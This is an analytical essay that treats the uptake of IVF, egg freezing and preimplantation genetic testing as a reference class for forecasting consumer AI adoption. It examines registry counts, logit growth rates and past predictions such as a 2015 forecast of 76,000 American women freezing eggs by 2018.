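# The uptake of IVF, egg freezing and embryo testing as a guide to forecasting consumer AI adoption

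## The three fertility technologies and the idea of a reference class

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which a doctor collects eggs from a woman's ovaries, an embryologist fertilises them in a laboratory, and the clinic places a resulting embryo in the womb. Two other techniques grew out of it. Egg freezing stores unfertilised eggs for later use. Preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) examines cells from an IVF embryo before anyone decides whether to transfer it. All three first succeeded between 1978 and 1990, so we now have decades of evidence on how many people took them up and how fast.

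Such a record is useful to technology forecasters, who often guess how quickly something new will spread by looking at how quickly comparable things spread before it. Here the new thing is consumer AI, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT and similar services that individuals choose to use. Someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot is using consumer AI, but a patient whose hospital runs their scan through its software is not, because the hospital made the choice.

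The fertility technologies and consumer AI do not obviously belong in the same reference class. IVF takes weeks and involves needles and sedation, while a chatbot takes a minute to try. In both cases, though, individuals decide for themselves whether to use something unfamiliar, sometimes at their own expense and sometimes despite other people's disapproval. Whether that similarity is enough to support a forecast depends on what the fertility technologies require of their users.

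### What a patient goes through

Clinics and registries count fertility treatment in cycles. A cycle is one course of treatment, and one patient may have several in a year. Each cycle takes most people four to six weeks, according to *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, a patient guide from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British clinics.

An IVF cycle usually starts by shutting down the patient's natural hormone production. This takes two to three weeks of daily injections or nasal spray, according to *What happens during IVF (in vitro fertilisation)* from Britain's NHS. The patient then has two more weeks of daily injections to make the ovaries produce several eggs, while the clinic tracks progress with tests or scans. Some patients skip the first stage, which shortens the whole cycle to about three weeks. A doctor collects the eggs in about half an hour,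 under sedation or general anaesthetic. An embryologist mixes them with sperm or, if the sperm are few or swim poorly, injects a single sperm into each egg. The embryos grow for two to six days, and the clinic transfers the strongest to the womb. Transferring two at once raises the chance of twins, so the clinic normally freezes any other good embryos for the patient to use later.

The first IVF birth, which the Nobel Assembly's *Illustrated information* dates to 25 July 1978, did not follow this sequence. *The Evolution of In Vitro Fertilization Practices in Saudi Arabia* reports that Robert Edwards and his colleagues gave up on hormone drugs in late 1977. They worked instead with the single egg that each patient released naturally, and collected urine every two or three hours to catch the moment just before ovulation. Clinics still offer IVF without drugs, but its success rates are significantly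 lower. IVF therefore changed a good deal after its launch, so its uptake is not that of a single, unchanging product.

Egg freezing starts the same way as IVF but stops after the eggs are collected. This takes two to three weeks, according to HFEA's *Egg freezing*, and most patients under 38 get about 7 to 14 eggs. If the patient returns, the clinic thaws the eggs, injects those that survive with sperm and transfers an embryo. In Britain in 2023, the average age was 35 at freezing and 40 at thawing. Freezing eggs and using them are therefore separate decisions, made years apart, and many people never make the second. The return rate is the share of people who froze eggs and later came back to use them.

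The first pregnancy from a frozen egg dates from 1986, according to *Evidence-based outcomes after oocyte cryopreservation for donor oocyte in vitro fertilization* (2021), a guideline from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). The early method cooled eggs slowly, and ice crystals formed inside them. Vitrification cools them so fast that few crystals form. One meta-analysis that ASRM reviewed found that 85% of vitrified eggs survived thawing, against 65% of slowly cooled ones. Not every surviving egg leads to a birth, however. At age 38, a woman needs roughly 25 to 30 frozen eggs for a reasonable chance of one child, according to ASRM's *Planned oocyte cryopreservation to preserve future reproductive potential* (2024). Each round of injections and collection yields 7 to 14 eggs, so she would need at least two rounds. A count of freezing cycles therefore overstates the number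 of people freezing eggs.

PGT takes place between fertilisation and transfer, whereas amniocentesis tests a pregnancy already under way. An embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo, now mostly on day five or six, and a laboratory tests their DNA. *Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis* explains that the test only informs the choice of which embryo to transfer and does not alter the embryo's genes. Clinicians first used PGT in 1990. According to *Pre‐implantation genetic testing*, Handyside and colleagues determined the sex of embryos for patients with X-linked recessive diseases, which mostly affect boys, and avoided passing the disease on by selecting female embryos.

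The tests now go by several abbreviations. PGT-M tests for a known single-gene disorder in the family, PGT-A for an abnormal number of chromosomes, PGT-SR for structural rearrangements of chromosomes, which can cause miscarriage, and PGT-P for risks and traits influenced by many genes. Older papers use the terms preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) and preimplantation genetic screening (PGS), which is now called PGT-A. The names varied from the start, and *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* lists five that appeared in print between 1985 and 1990. PGT requires an IVF embryo, so it can never have more users than IVF.

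### Treatment, precaution, optional extra

Most IVF treats infertility, which affects more than 10% of couples according to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2010) on Edwards's prize. The HFEA says doctors might recommend it to women with blocked fallopian tubes, men with low sperm counts, and couples for whom simpler treatments have failed or whose infertility has no known cause. The exceptions include patients who use a surrogate and couples who could conceive without help but use IVF to test their embryos for a genetic disorder they carry. Most people without such problems have no reason to want IVF.

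The reasons for egg freezing are more mixed. Some patients freeze eggs before cancer treatment that could destroy their fertility. The HFEA estimates that at least 15% of British freezing cycles between 2018 and 2022 were for medical reasons of this kind. It does not collect patients' reasons, so the remaining 85% is an upper limit on elective egg freezing, in which patients store their own eggs in case of later age-related infertility, without an illness that requires it.

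ASRM prefers the word "planned" to "elective". Its ethics committee argues that "elective" trivialises the procedure, since the infertility that the patient hopes to avoid will be a real medical condition if it arrives. That is a fair ethical point, and it also describes the purchase, since the buyer pays and has the injections now for a need that may never arise. The younger she is, the better her eggs and the less likely she is to use them. Elective freezing differs from IVF more in the timing and uncertainty of the need than in its seriousness.

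PGT-A is optional in another way, because the patient is already in the clinic and is deciding whether to buy an extra test. HFEA's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A)* classes it as an "add-on", a non-essential extra that a clinic may offer on top of proven treatment. PGT-M is harder to call an extra, because for a family with a known disorder the test may be the whole reason for having IVF.

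People don't need a diagnosis to use a chatbot. In this respect consumer AI is more like elective egg freezing or PGT-A than like ordinary IVF, although it resembles none of them in effort or cost.

### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency, they distinguished two kinds of evidence. A publisher predicting a new novel's sales can consider its author, style and plot (singular information) or how novels generally sell (distributional information). They argued that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is limited, and neglect distributional information even when it is available.

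*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about this from his own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, but he had not thought to use this history when the team made its estimate. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years.

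Flyvbjerg, who applied the method to the costs of roads and railways, set it out in three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the cases to be truly comparable.
2. Collect the outcomes of those cases and work out their distribution.
3. Place the new case in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The forecaster can still take account of what is special about the new case, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for how much weight it deserves. Suppose books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor who can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time has a hunch that a new one will sell 12,000. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a rough measure of the editor's skill, 0.6, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. The corrected forecast moves that fraction of the way from the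 average to the hunch. An editor with no skill would therefore forecast the average, while this one would forecast 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

All of this assumes that the forecaster has the right class, and there may be no such thing. A single case belongs to many classes at once, and they can give different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout present. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a scout, and about 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. (Strictly, these numbers give Alfred away.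 Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, only ten people paid, and he is the only person who could be both. The puzzle needs slightly different figures, but its point survives.)

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem shrinks for someone who makes thousands of predictions, because when two models disagree, the data can show that at least one is wrong. This helps little with a single forecast, and the spread of consumer AI is close to a single case. A forecaster could group it with free websites, smartphones, office software, or inventions that made people morally uneasy. IVF belongs in the last group and probably in none of the others.

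There is also no neutral way to pick a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky noticed the difficulty even with books, where the class might be the same author's books, books on the same topic, or all hardback novels. Flyvbjerg conceded that the choice gets harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found that assembling a suitable class was one of its main challenges. They also report that researchers who wanted to estimate the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has built, recommended comparing them with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The case for using fertility technologies to forecast AI adoption likewise has to rest on similarities in how people encounter the technologies, because their functions are not alike.

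Three technologies also make a very small reference class, and they are not independent cases, because egg freezing and PGT use IVF's clinics, drugs and procedures. Separate figures for different countries only add observations of the same three technologies.

### Adoption curves

Kahneman and Tversky also suggested measuring a different quantity when cases look too different to compare. For example, two unrelated development projects can be compared by the percentage by which each overran its budget, even if their costs have nothing in common. The usual measure for comparing the spread of technologies is the adoption curve, which plots over time the share of possible users who have adopted a technology.

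The adoption curve is often S-shaped. The share of users grows slowly in absolute terms at first, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling as the remaining non-users become harder to win over. The doubling time, which is how long the share takes to double, is a natural measure for the early years. It lengthens as the share rises toward the ceiling, and once the share has passed half the ceiling, it can't double again.

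A steadier measure is the logit growth rate, which is the yearly change in ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the share of users, p, divided by the share of non-users, 1 − p. This rate stays constant along a logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of the S, provided that the ceiling is 100%. In an invented example, two products both grow from 2% to 3.9% of possible users in a year, so they have the same logit growth rate that year, but the first will eventually reach everybody and the second will stop at 10%.

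| Year | Share, ceiling 100% | Logit growth rate | Share, ceiling 10% | Logit growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | – | 2.0% | – |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.69 | 3.9% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 6.2% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 0.69 | 8.1% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 24.6% | 0.69 | 9.2% | 0.13 |

The two products' figures are indistinguishable after one year, but by the fourth year one product has well over twice as many users as the other. A falling logit growth rate is an early sign of a low ceiling, though in real data a price rise or a bad year could equally cause it.

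The maximum uptake depends on who counts as a possible user. If the possible users of IVF are infertile couples, uptake could in principle approach 100%. If they are all couples, the Nobel Assembly's figure for infertility suggests a limit somewhere above 10%, plus any fertile couples who use IVF to have their embryos tested. In the same year, PGT-A can be common as a share of IVF cycles but rare as a share of births. The possible users of consumer AI are more or less everyone with an internet connection, and no medical condition identifies in advance who will want it.

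## Registry counts: how many people have used each technology

British and American law requires fertility clinics to report their treatments, so the counts are more complete than those for most things people buy. The British register goes back to August 1991, according to *Fertility Trends* (2026), HFEA's guide to the quality of its data. American clinics report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) under a 1992 law, and most also report to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), an affiliate of ASRM.

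These bodies publish counts of cycles, patients, embryo transfers and babies. The four counts have grown at quite different rates, so a forecaster has to know which one a headline uses.

### IVF

The number of British IVF patients almost tripled in three decades, from around 19,000 a year in the early 1990s to 53,000 in 2024, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026). This works out at about 3.5% a year. IVF babies made up under 1.4% of British births in 2004 and 3.2% in 2024, when there were about 21,400 of them. (The HFEA also gives the 2004 share as one birth in 65, or 1.5%, so the starting point is slightly uncertain.)

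In the last ten of those years, the number of patients grew by only about 1% a year. Roughly four-fifths of the increase came from female same-sex couples and single patients, two groups that had been small to begin with. Between 2014 and 2024, patients in female same-sex couples rose from about 1,000 to 2,800, and single patients from 1,100 to 3,700. Patients in opposite-sex couples, the original users of IVF, rose only from about 46,000 to 47,000. Births can rise faster than patient numbers because the treatment has improved. About 20% of transferred embryos led to a birth in 2014, and about 30% did in 2024.

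American IVF is growing a little faster, with births rising about 4% a year. SART's member clinics reported 89,208 babies for 2021 and 91,771 for 2022 (Contemporary OB/GYN, *SART data indicates rise in IVF use in 2022*, 2024). The total reached 95,860 in 2023 (ASRM, *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born*, 2025) and 100,158 in 2024 (ASRM, *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF*, 2026). Leondires (2026) calculates in *1 in 36 Babies Is Now Born Through IVF*, an article on his fertility clinic's website, that the 2024 total was roughly one American birth in 36, or 2.8%.

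Neither country seems to be near a natural ceiling, since people in some places use IVF more. In Australia, IVF accounts for one birth in 16 (Lyne, *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*, University of New South Wales), about twice the British share. Within the United States, the 2021 share was 0.6% in Alabama and 5.4% in Massachusetts (US Department of Health and Human Services fact sheet, HHS 2024), a ninefold difference between two states with access to the same technology.

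Lyne describes a study that estimated 10 to 13 million IVF births worldwide between 1978 and 2018. Preliminary data added 3 to 4 million by 2024, for a total of 13 to 17 million. This total is of little use for an adoption curve, because it rises every year even if demand is falling, though it is often cited as evidence of how far IVF has spread. The announcement also puts the current pace at one birth every 35 seconds, or about 900,000 a year. That does not fit well with the average of 500,000 to 670,000 a year implied by 3 to 4 million births in the six years after 2018.

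### Cycles, patients and babies

HHS reports that American use of assisted reproductive technology, an official category that is over 99% IVF, more than doubled in the decade to 2021, while the number of babies born through it rose by 50%. Both figures are correct. The table shows the counts from CDC's *2021 National ART Summary* and growth rates calculated from them.

| United States | 2012 | 2021 | Multiple | Growth per year |
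|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cycles | 176,274 | 413,776 | 2.3 | 9.9% |
| Banking cycles (eggs or embryos frozen for later) | 18,585 | 167,689 | 9.0 | 27.7% |
| Embryo transfers | 134,471 | 202,121 | 1.5 | 4.6% |
| Deliveries with a live birth | 51,286 | 91,906 | 1.8 | 6.7% |
| Babies | 65,151 | 97,128 | 1.5 | 4.5% |

Cycles grew fastest because clinics reorganised the treatment. A patient might have her eggs collected in March, freeze all the embryos while a laboratory tests them, and have one transferred in June. She would probably call that one round of IVF, but the CDC counts two cycles, one for banking and one for transfer. Ten years earlier, the clinic might well have transferred a fresh embryo within days, and the CDC would have counted one cycle. Banking cycles account for 63% of the growth in all cycles between 2012 and 2021. Other cycles grew by about 5% a year, close to the rate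 for transfers.

The number of IVF babies has grown more slowly than the number of deliveries because clinics now usually transfer one embryo at a time, so twins fell from 40% of American IVF babies in 2012 to 10% in 2021. Counting only babies therefore understates the growth in the number of families that IVF has helped.

Patients are the best unit for a comparison with chatbots, since an AI company reporting its weekly users also tries to count people. According to the CDC, 251,542 American patients had 435,426 cycles in 2022, or about 1.7 each. Births are a poor substitute because they leave out everyone whose treatment failed. In 2021 there were 238,126 patients and only 91,906 deliveries, although some of those patients were freezing eggs or embryos and not yet trying for a baby.

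The share of births is also a weak measure because it can rise without any new patients. Total American births fell from 3,664,292 in 2021 (HHS data, excluding Puerto Rico) to 3,591,328 in 2023 (Tecco, *State of Egg Freezing*, a review by the co-founder of an egg-freezing company). Dividing SART's babies by these totals gives a share of 2.43% in 2021 and 2.67% in 2023. If total births had stayed at their 2021 level, the 2023 share would have been 2.62%, so more than a fifth of the rise in IVF's share came from the fall in total births.

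Even the number of IVF babies in one country in one year depends on who is counting. For 2021 there are three American answers:

- 97,128, from treatment that started in 2021 at any clinic reporting to the CDC. Some of these babies arrived in 2022.
- 89,208, from SART's member clinics alone.
- 86,146, for babies who arrived during 2021 and whose mothers lived in the United States.

The largest count is 13% above the smallest, a gap equal to almost three years of growth, so mixing counts can produce a false jump. HHS uses the lowest count and puts IVF's share of births at 2.3% in 2021, while CDC uses the broadest and puts it at 2.6% in 2022. CDC's own count of IVF babies grew by 1.2% between those years, but comparing the two percentages would suggest that IVF's share of births grew by an eighth.

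*Use of Fertility Services in Women Ages 20−49 in the United States* (Nugent and Chandra, 2025) draws on a household survey instead of clinic records. It estimates from interviews with 4,856 women in 2022 and 2023 that 1.6% had ever used IVF or a related procedure. Because so few women had used it, the sampling error is large relative to the estimate, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.1%. Many of the younger women may also use IVF later. In the same survey, 10.4% had received some medical help to get pregnant, including tests and ovulation drugs, so roughly one in seven of the women who had received help had used IVF. An adoption curve is supposed to plot the share of possible users, and one in seven is closer to that than 1.6% is, although it leaves out infertile women who never saw a doctor about it.

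### Egg freezing

Egg freezing has grown much faster than IVF, from a far lower base. HFEA counted about 700 British patients in 2014 and 5,580 in 2024, an eightfold increase, or 23% a year. These figures include people who froze eggs for medical reasons. HealthDay (2025) reports that Mabel Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles used SART's database to count only planned freezing in the United States, and found 4,153 patients in 2014 and 16,436 in 2021. That is growth of 22% a year, almost the same rate as in Britain, though the two countries have very different health systems.

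Most American reports count cycles, for which a longer series is available.

| Year | US egg-freezing cycles | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 7,600 | – |
| 2020 | about 16,800 | – |
| 2021 | 24,560 | +46% |
| 2022 | 29,803 | +21% |
| 2023 | 39,269 | +32% |

The 2015 figure comes from an article quoted on Human Progress, a website about long-run trends. The 2020 figure is calculated from the 2021 count and the 46% rise that Cofertility, Tecco's company, reports for that year. The 2021 and 2022 counts come from Contemporary OB/GYN, and the 2023 count comes from Tecco. Growth averaged 17% a year from 2015 to 2020 and 33% a year from 2020 to 2023. The pandemic may have held down the 2020 total, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

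Tecco's article also shows that these numbers are easy to misreport. It gives the increase from 2022 to 2023 as 39.2%, but the number of cycles rose by 32%. It states that over 40,000 people froze their eggs in 2023, but there were fewer than 40,000 cycles, and some patients had more than one.

Published cycle totals count the repeat rounds that many patients need. They also include patients who freeze their eggs for medical reasons, whom researchers leave out when they study elective freezing. *Utilization of Cryopreserved Oocytes in Patients With Poor Ovarian Response* started with 77,319 American egg-freezing cycles between 2014 and 2020. After it excluded medical and other indications and grouped repeat cycles by patient, 47,363 women remained. Counting every cycle as a woman who chose to freeze her eggs would have overstated their number by more than 60%.

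Counting every banking cycle as egg freezing would be a far bigger mistake. The CDC's 167,689 banking cycles in 2021 cover embryos as well as eggs, and many belong to IVF patients who plan to use their embryos within months. Only 8.7% of all American cycles that year, or about 36,000, were for preserving fertility, and some of those patients will have frozen embryos. SART counted 24,560 egg-freezing cycles.

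Growth in egg freezing may have paused in Britain. According to HFEA, the number of cycles in 2024 was about the same as in 2023, making 2024 the first year since 2020 without an increase. Demand could be nearing a ceiling, or 2024 could have been a bad year for sales. American data cannot yet help explain the pause, because ASRM's announcement of the 2024 results gives no separate count for egg freezing.

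### How many come back for their eggs

Very few of the women in these counts have used their frozen eggs. Of the American patients who froze eggs between 2014 and 2016, 5.7% returned to use them within five to seven years, according to a study reported by HealthDay. Among all patients in the study who had eggs thawed, 28.9% had a baby. Multiplying the two rates suggests that fewer than 2% of the 2014–16 group had a child from their frozen eggs in that time.

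Five to seven years is a short wait for a product that people buy in their mid-thirties to use around 40 or later. Lindsay Kroener, the study's senior author, made this point to BioNews, a British news service on fertility and genetics, and said that more of the younger patients may yet return. Longer studies support her:

- In the Netherlands, 12.3% of women who had stored eggs or embryos for any reason returned within five years and 25.5% within ten, according to *Outcomes of female fertility preservation with cryopreservation of oocytes or embryos*.
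- At one American centre, 38.1% of the 231 patients who froze eggs between 2005 and 2009 had thawed them 10 to 15 years later, according to *Planned oocyte cryopreservation-10-15-year follow-up* (2021).

The American centre's patients were 38 on average when they froze their eggs, whereas the average American patient in 2021 was not quite 35, so the centre's patients had less time left to conceive without the frozen eggs. They also bought the procedure when it was rare, and early buyers may have been more determined to have children. The share of today's patients who come back may therefore be lower than 38%.

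Age probably also explains some of the variation in return rates among other studies. At a London hospital where the average age was 37, *Outcomes of Social Egg Freezing* found that 16% of 167 women returned within about seven years, nearly three times the American rate over a similar period. *Oocyte cryopreservation review* describes a study in which 7.4% of women returned, and those who were 38 or over when they froze their eggs were about twice as likely to return as younger women. Although that study covered 14 years, it included recent patients, and the eggs had been stored for an average of 3.7 years. The 10-to-15-year study found no such difference by age, perhaps because even its younger patients had by then reached the age at which they would need the eggs.

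By the time of that study, 88 of the 231 women who had frozen their eggs had thawed them, and 27 had had a baby from them. Of all 231 women, 47% were still paying to store their eggs or at least had not given them up, 12% had discarded them and 3% had moved them to another clinic.

The adoption curve for using frozen eggs therefore starts years after the curve for buying the procedure and rises to a much lower level. Egg freezing may still have given peace of mind, as insurance does, to a woman who later conceived without using her frozen eggs. But the series growing 22% or 23% a year measures purchases. For AI, this resembles counting new accounts or subscriptions, and weekly use is a more demanding measure.

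### Embryo testing

The share of American IVF treatments that include PGT has risen from a minority to about half in less than a decade. *Utilization of preimplantation genetic testing in the USA* (Roche, Racowsky and Harper, 2021) used SART data to count treatments in which the patient had her first embryo transfer within a year of egg collection. The number that included PGT rose from 18,805 in 2014 to 54,442 in 2017, or 43% a year. Later transfers of tested embryos, counted separately, grew faster, from 2,946 to 14,361. One round of testing can supply several transfers, so adding the two series would count some patients' tests more than once.

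In 2018, 37.7% of IVF cycles included preimplantation genetic testing (PGT), according to CDC figures cited in *Impact of in vitro fertilization state mandates for third party insurance coverage*, a review of American insurance law. By 2021, 52.4% of embryo transfers involved at least one tested embryo, according to the CDC. Because the first figure is a share of cycles and the second a share of transfers, comparing them gives only a rough guide to the growth in testing.

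In the CDC's summary for 2021, clinics gave PGT as a reason for treatment in 16.6% of cycles, only a third of the share of transfers that included it. Part of the gap arises because the 16.6% includes cycles with no transfer. Much of the rest probably comes from patients who have IVF for another reason, such as blocked fallopian tubes, and add the test. A forecaster who used the 16.6% would conclude that PGT was a specialist procedure, even though half of all transfers already included it.

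PGT remains rare among all births. If tested embryos lead to births about as often as untested ones, PGT was involved in roughly 52% of the 2.6% of American births that came from IVF, or about 1.4% of all births.

Other regions started later or have moved more slowly. *Assisted reproductive technologies in Latin America* reports that PGT followed 11.5% of egg collections in 2017 and 30.8% in 2022, counting patients who used their own eggs and produced at least one mature egg. In 2022 the share ranged from 19% for women under 35 to 39% for those aged 40 or over. In the United States, by contrast, Roche and colleagues found that younger women used PGT in a larger share of their treatments.

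European figures are lower and less steady. *ART in Europe, 2018* puts PGT at 4.3% of cycles in 2017 and 7.1% in 2018, and *ART in Europe, 2019* puts it at 6.9% in 2019. The number of PGT cycles rose smoothly over the same period, by about 30% a year, from 37,303 to 48,294 to 64,089. Together, the counts and percentages imply that the total number of cycles fell from about 870,000 to 680,000 and then rose to 930,000. Fertility treatment across a continent is unlikely to have swung so much in two years, and a change in which countries were included in the total is a more plausible cause. The raw counts are probably the better guide, although they also depend on which countries report, and between 24 and 27 did so in these years.

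There is no comparable series for PGT-P, which tests embryos for traits and risks that many genes influence. The CDC groups all embryo testing together, and the HFEA's definitions list only PGT-A, PGT-M and PGT-SR. Any estimate of how many people have used PGT-P therefore has to come from other sources, such as the testing companies' own figures.

### What the registers miss

National registers count treatments at clinics in the country rather than treatments received by its residents. The HFEA notes that the British register includes foreign patients and some babies born abroad, yet the official share divides these babies by births in the United Kingdom. A British patient treated in Spain is missing from the register, even if she gives birth in Britain. The first error raises the official share and the second lowers it, but it is uncertain whether they cancel out.

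Coverage is a bigger problem for SART than for the official registers, since clinics choose whether to join. ASRM says SART members perform 95% of American IVF cycles, but SART's totals were only 89% of the CDC's in 2021 and 90% in 2022, so the missing share is about twice the 5% that ASRM's figure implies. SART's membership has barely changed since 2021, which matters for anyone using its figures to measure growth. Tecco reports a fall from 453 clinics in 2021 to 360, but 453 was the number of clinics that reported to the CDC, and 80% of them, or about 362, belonged to SART.

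The CDC's fuller count may not continue. ASRM's *The Impact of Federal Funding Cuts on Patients, Providers, and the Field* reports that in April 2025 the federal government laid off the entire team that collected and published it. The government said the important work would go on, and a contractor that has gathered the data since 2004 could still receive clinics' reports, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). The latest national totals on the CDC's summary page are for 2022. Extending the series means switching to SART's numbers, which are about a tenth lower for cycles, so the switch itself would produce a drop that could be mistaken for a fall in demand.

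The HFEA has still not validated British data for 2020 and 2021, after moving its register to a new database. The counts for those years are probably too low because some records are missing, and the pandemic also cut the number of treatments in 2020. A growth rate measured from either year will be too high. Birth figures for 2024 are also provisional, so the 3.2% share may change slightly.

Patient numbers are the most useful figures for a forecaster, but also among the least exact. The HFEA treats its patient totals as estimates because some British patients register at several clinics, not always under consistent details. Adding up the yearly figures also doesn't show how many people have ever had IVF, because a patient whose treatment runs from November to February is counted in both years.

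International comparisons of cycles are riskier still, because there is no standard definition of a cycle. The CDC counts a cycle from when a woman starts taking drugs or being monitored with the intention of having treatment. The HFEA counts an embryo transfer as a cycle, or the equivalent stage if there is no embryo, and counts each later transfer of a frozen embryo as another cycle. Frozen transfers rose from 24% of British IVF cycles in 2014 to 48% in 2024, so Britain's cycle count, too, partly reflects changes in clinical practice.

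### Growth rates on a common scale

The logit growth rate makes these series easier to compare. IVF's share of British births rose from 1.4% to 3.2% in 20 years, which gives:

(ln(0.032/0.968) − ln(0.014/0.986)) / 20 = (−3.41 + 4.25) / 20 ≈ 0.042 a year

Starting from one birth in 65 instead gives just under 0.04, so the uncertainty about 2004 makes little difference.

It is hard to say who the possible users of egg freezing are, but its logit growth rate can be estimated without defining that population. When only a tiny share of people have adopted something, the share of non-users is so close to 100% that it hardly affects the calculation. The growth rate is then almost equal to the yearly change in the logarithm of the number of users, provided that the population's size is steady. For Britain, that is ln(5,580/700) / 10 ≈ 0.21.

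| Series | Start | End | Logit growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, share of British births | 1.4% (2004) | 3.2% (2024) | 0.04 |
| IVF, share of US births | 2.4% (2021) | 2.7% (2023) | 0.05 |
| Egg freezing, British patients | 700 (2014) | 5,580 (2024) | 0.21 |
| Egg freezing, US patients | 4,153 (2014) | 16,436 (2021) | 0.20 |
| PGT, share of Latin American egg collections | 11.5% (2017) | 30.8% (2022) | 0.25 |

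The three technologies were about the same age when these series began. The British IVF series starts 26 years after the first IVF birth, the egg-freezing series 28 years after the first pregnancy from a frozen egg, and the PGT series 27 years after clinicians first used the test. Yet egg freezing and PGT then grew about five times as fast as IVF. A forecaster would have learned very little about a technology's pace of growth from its age.

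The fertility technologies spread at different rates, so there is no single growth rate to apply to AI. A small share of users would double in about 17 years at the British IVF rate, but in about three and a half years at the egg-freezing rate. A forecaster who uses this reference class first has to decide whether AI resembles IVF, egg freezing or embryo testing.

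## The record of predictions, checked against the counts

Scientists, lawyers and businesspeople have been predicting the spread of these technologies for a century, and the counts are now good enough to check some of their predictions. We can score a prediction only if it includes a quantity and a date, and most do not. Some of the best-known predictions are also milder in the original than in the version people repeat.

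### Babies without pregnancy

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane set the earliest dates. In a paper he read to a Cambridge society in 1923, he introduced the word "ectogenesis" for growing a baby outside the womb, according to Lancaster University's *Ectogenesis*. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, he predicted the first such birth in 1951 and 60,000 a year in France by 1968. He also predicted that by about 2073, fewer than 30% of British children would be "born of woman".

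Haldane attributed these dates to an imaginary and "rather stupid" undergraduate writing an essay 150 years later. Speaking for himself, he said that he found the development neither impossible nor improbable. It seems fair to judge him on the general claim and treat the dates more leniently.

Both of the predicted dates that have passed were wrong, because nobody has yet grown a baby from fertilisation to birth outside a womb. IVF achieved only the first stage, and the first IVF birth came 27 years after Haldane's date for the whole process. The Conversation's *From frozen ovaries to lab-grown babies* reports that laboratories can grow an embryo for about two weeks and that babies born at 22 to 24 weeks can survive, but no method exists for sustaining development in the months between. The article describes laboratory-grown babies as unlikely within 40 years but possible within 100.

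The first IVF birth, in 1978, prompted plenty of talk about the future of humanity but few predictions specific enough to check. Wu's *Making Multiple Babies* quotes two of the people doing the work, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who wrote in 1980 that they had to raise their success rate for the hundreds of patients on their waiting lists. A little over a decade later, Britain alone had 19,000 IVF patients a year. Opinion polls would not have helped a forecaster much either, because the share of Americans who said they would use IVF if infertile rose from 18% in 1969 to 53% in a later poll, according to Bostrom's *Genetic Interventions*.

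### 76,000 women a year

The clearest failure concerns egg freezing. In July 2015 Alter (2015), in *The Truth About Freezing Your Eggs*, an article for TIME magazine, reported an estimate by Gina Bartasi, the founder of a New York company called EggBanxx. Bartasi expected 76,000 American women a year to be freezing their eggs by 2018. The same article gave SART's counts up to that point, which were just over 500 cycles in 2009 and just under 5,000 in 2013. Getting from 5,000 to 76,000 in five years requires annual growth of:

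(76,000 / 5,000)^(1/5) − 1 = 15.2^0.2 − 1 ≈ 0.72, or 72%

That prediction was slightly below the recent trend, though it sounds absurd now. Going from 500 to 5,000 in four years is growth of 78% a year, and another five years at that pace would have produced about 89,000. Alter does not explain how Bartasi reached the number, but extending the recent curve and lowering it slightly would give the same result.

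The recent curve was a poor guide because it covered an unusual period. Vitrification was replacing slow cooling, and in 2012 ASRM stopped calling egg freezing experimental. The number of users had also started near zero, which makes large percentage increases easy. By the time the article appeared, growth had slowed. Counts for 2015 range from more than 6,000 women, according to CCRM, a chain of fertility clinics, to nearly 8,000 in WINFertility's *Why It's the Latest Fertility Trend*. Growth since 2013 had therefore been between 10% and 26% a year. Bartasi could not have known this in July 2015, because that year's treatments were still under way.

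Egg freezing in Britain also grew fastest early on. According to HFEA's *What you need to know about our new egg freezing report*, the number of women freezing their eggs rose by 460% between 2010 and 2016 and doubled between 2013 and 2016. That works out to growth of about 41% a year over the first three years and 26% a year over the next three.

| Year | Needed for the forecast | Recorded in the United States |
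|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,000 | just under 5,000 |
| 2015 | 14,800 | 6,000 to 8,000 |
| 2017 | 44,100 | nearly 11,000 |
| 2018 | 76,000 | about 13,300 |
| 2023 | – | 39,269 (cycles) |

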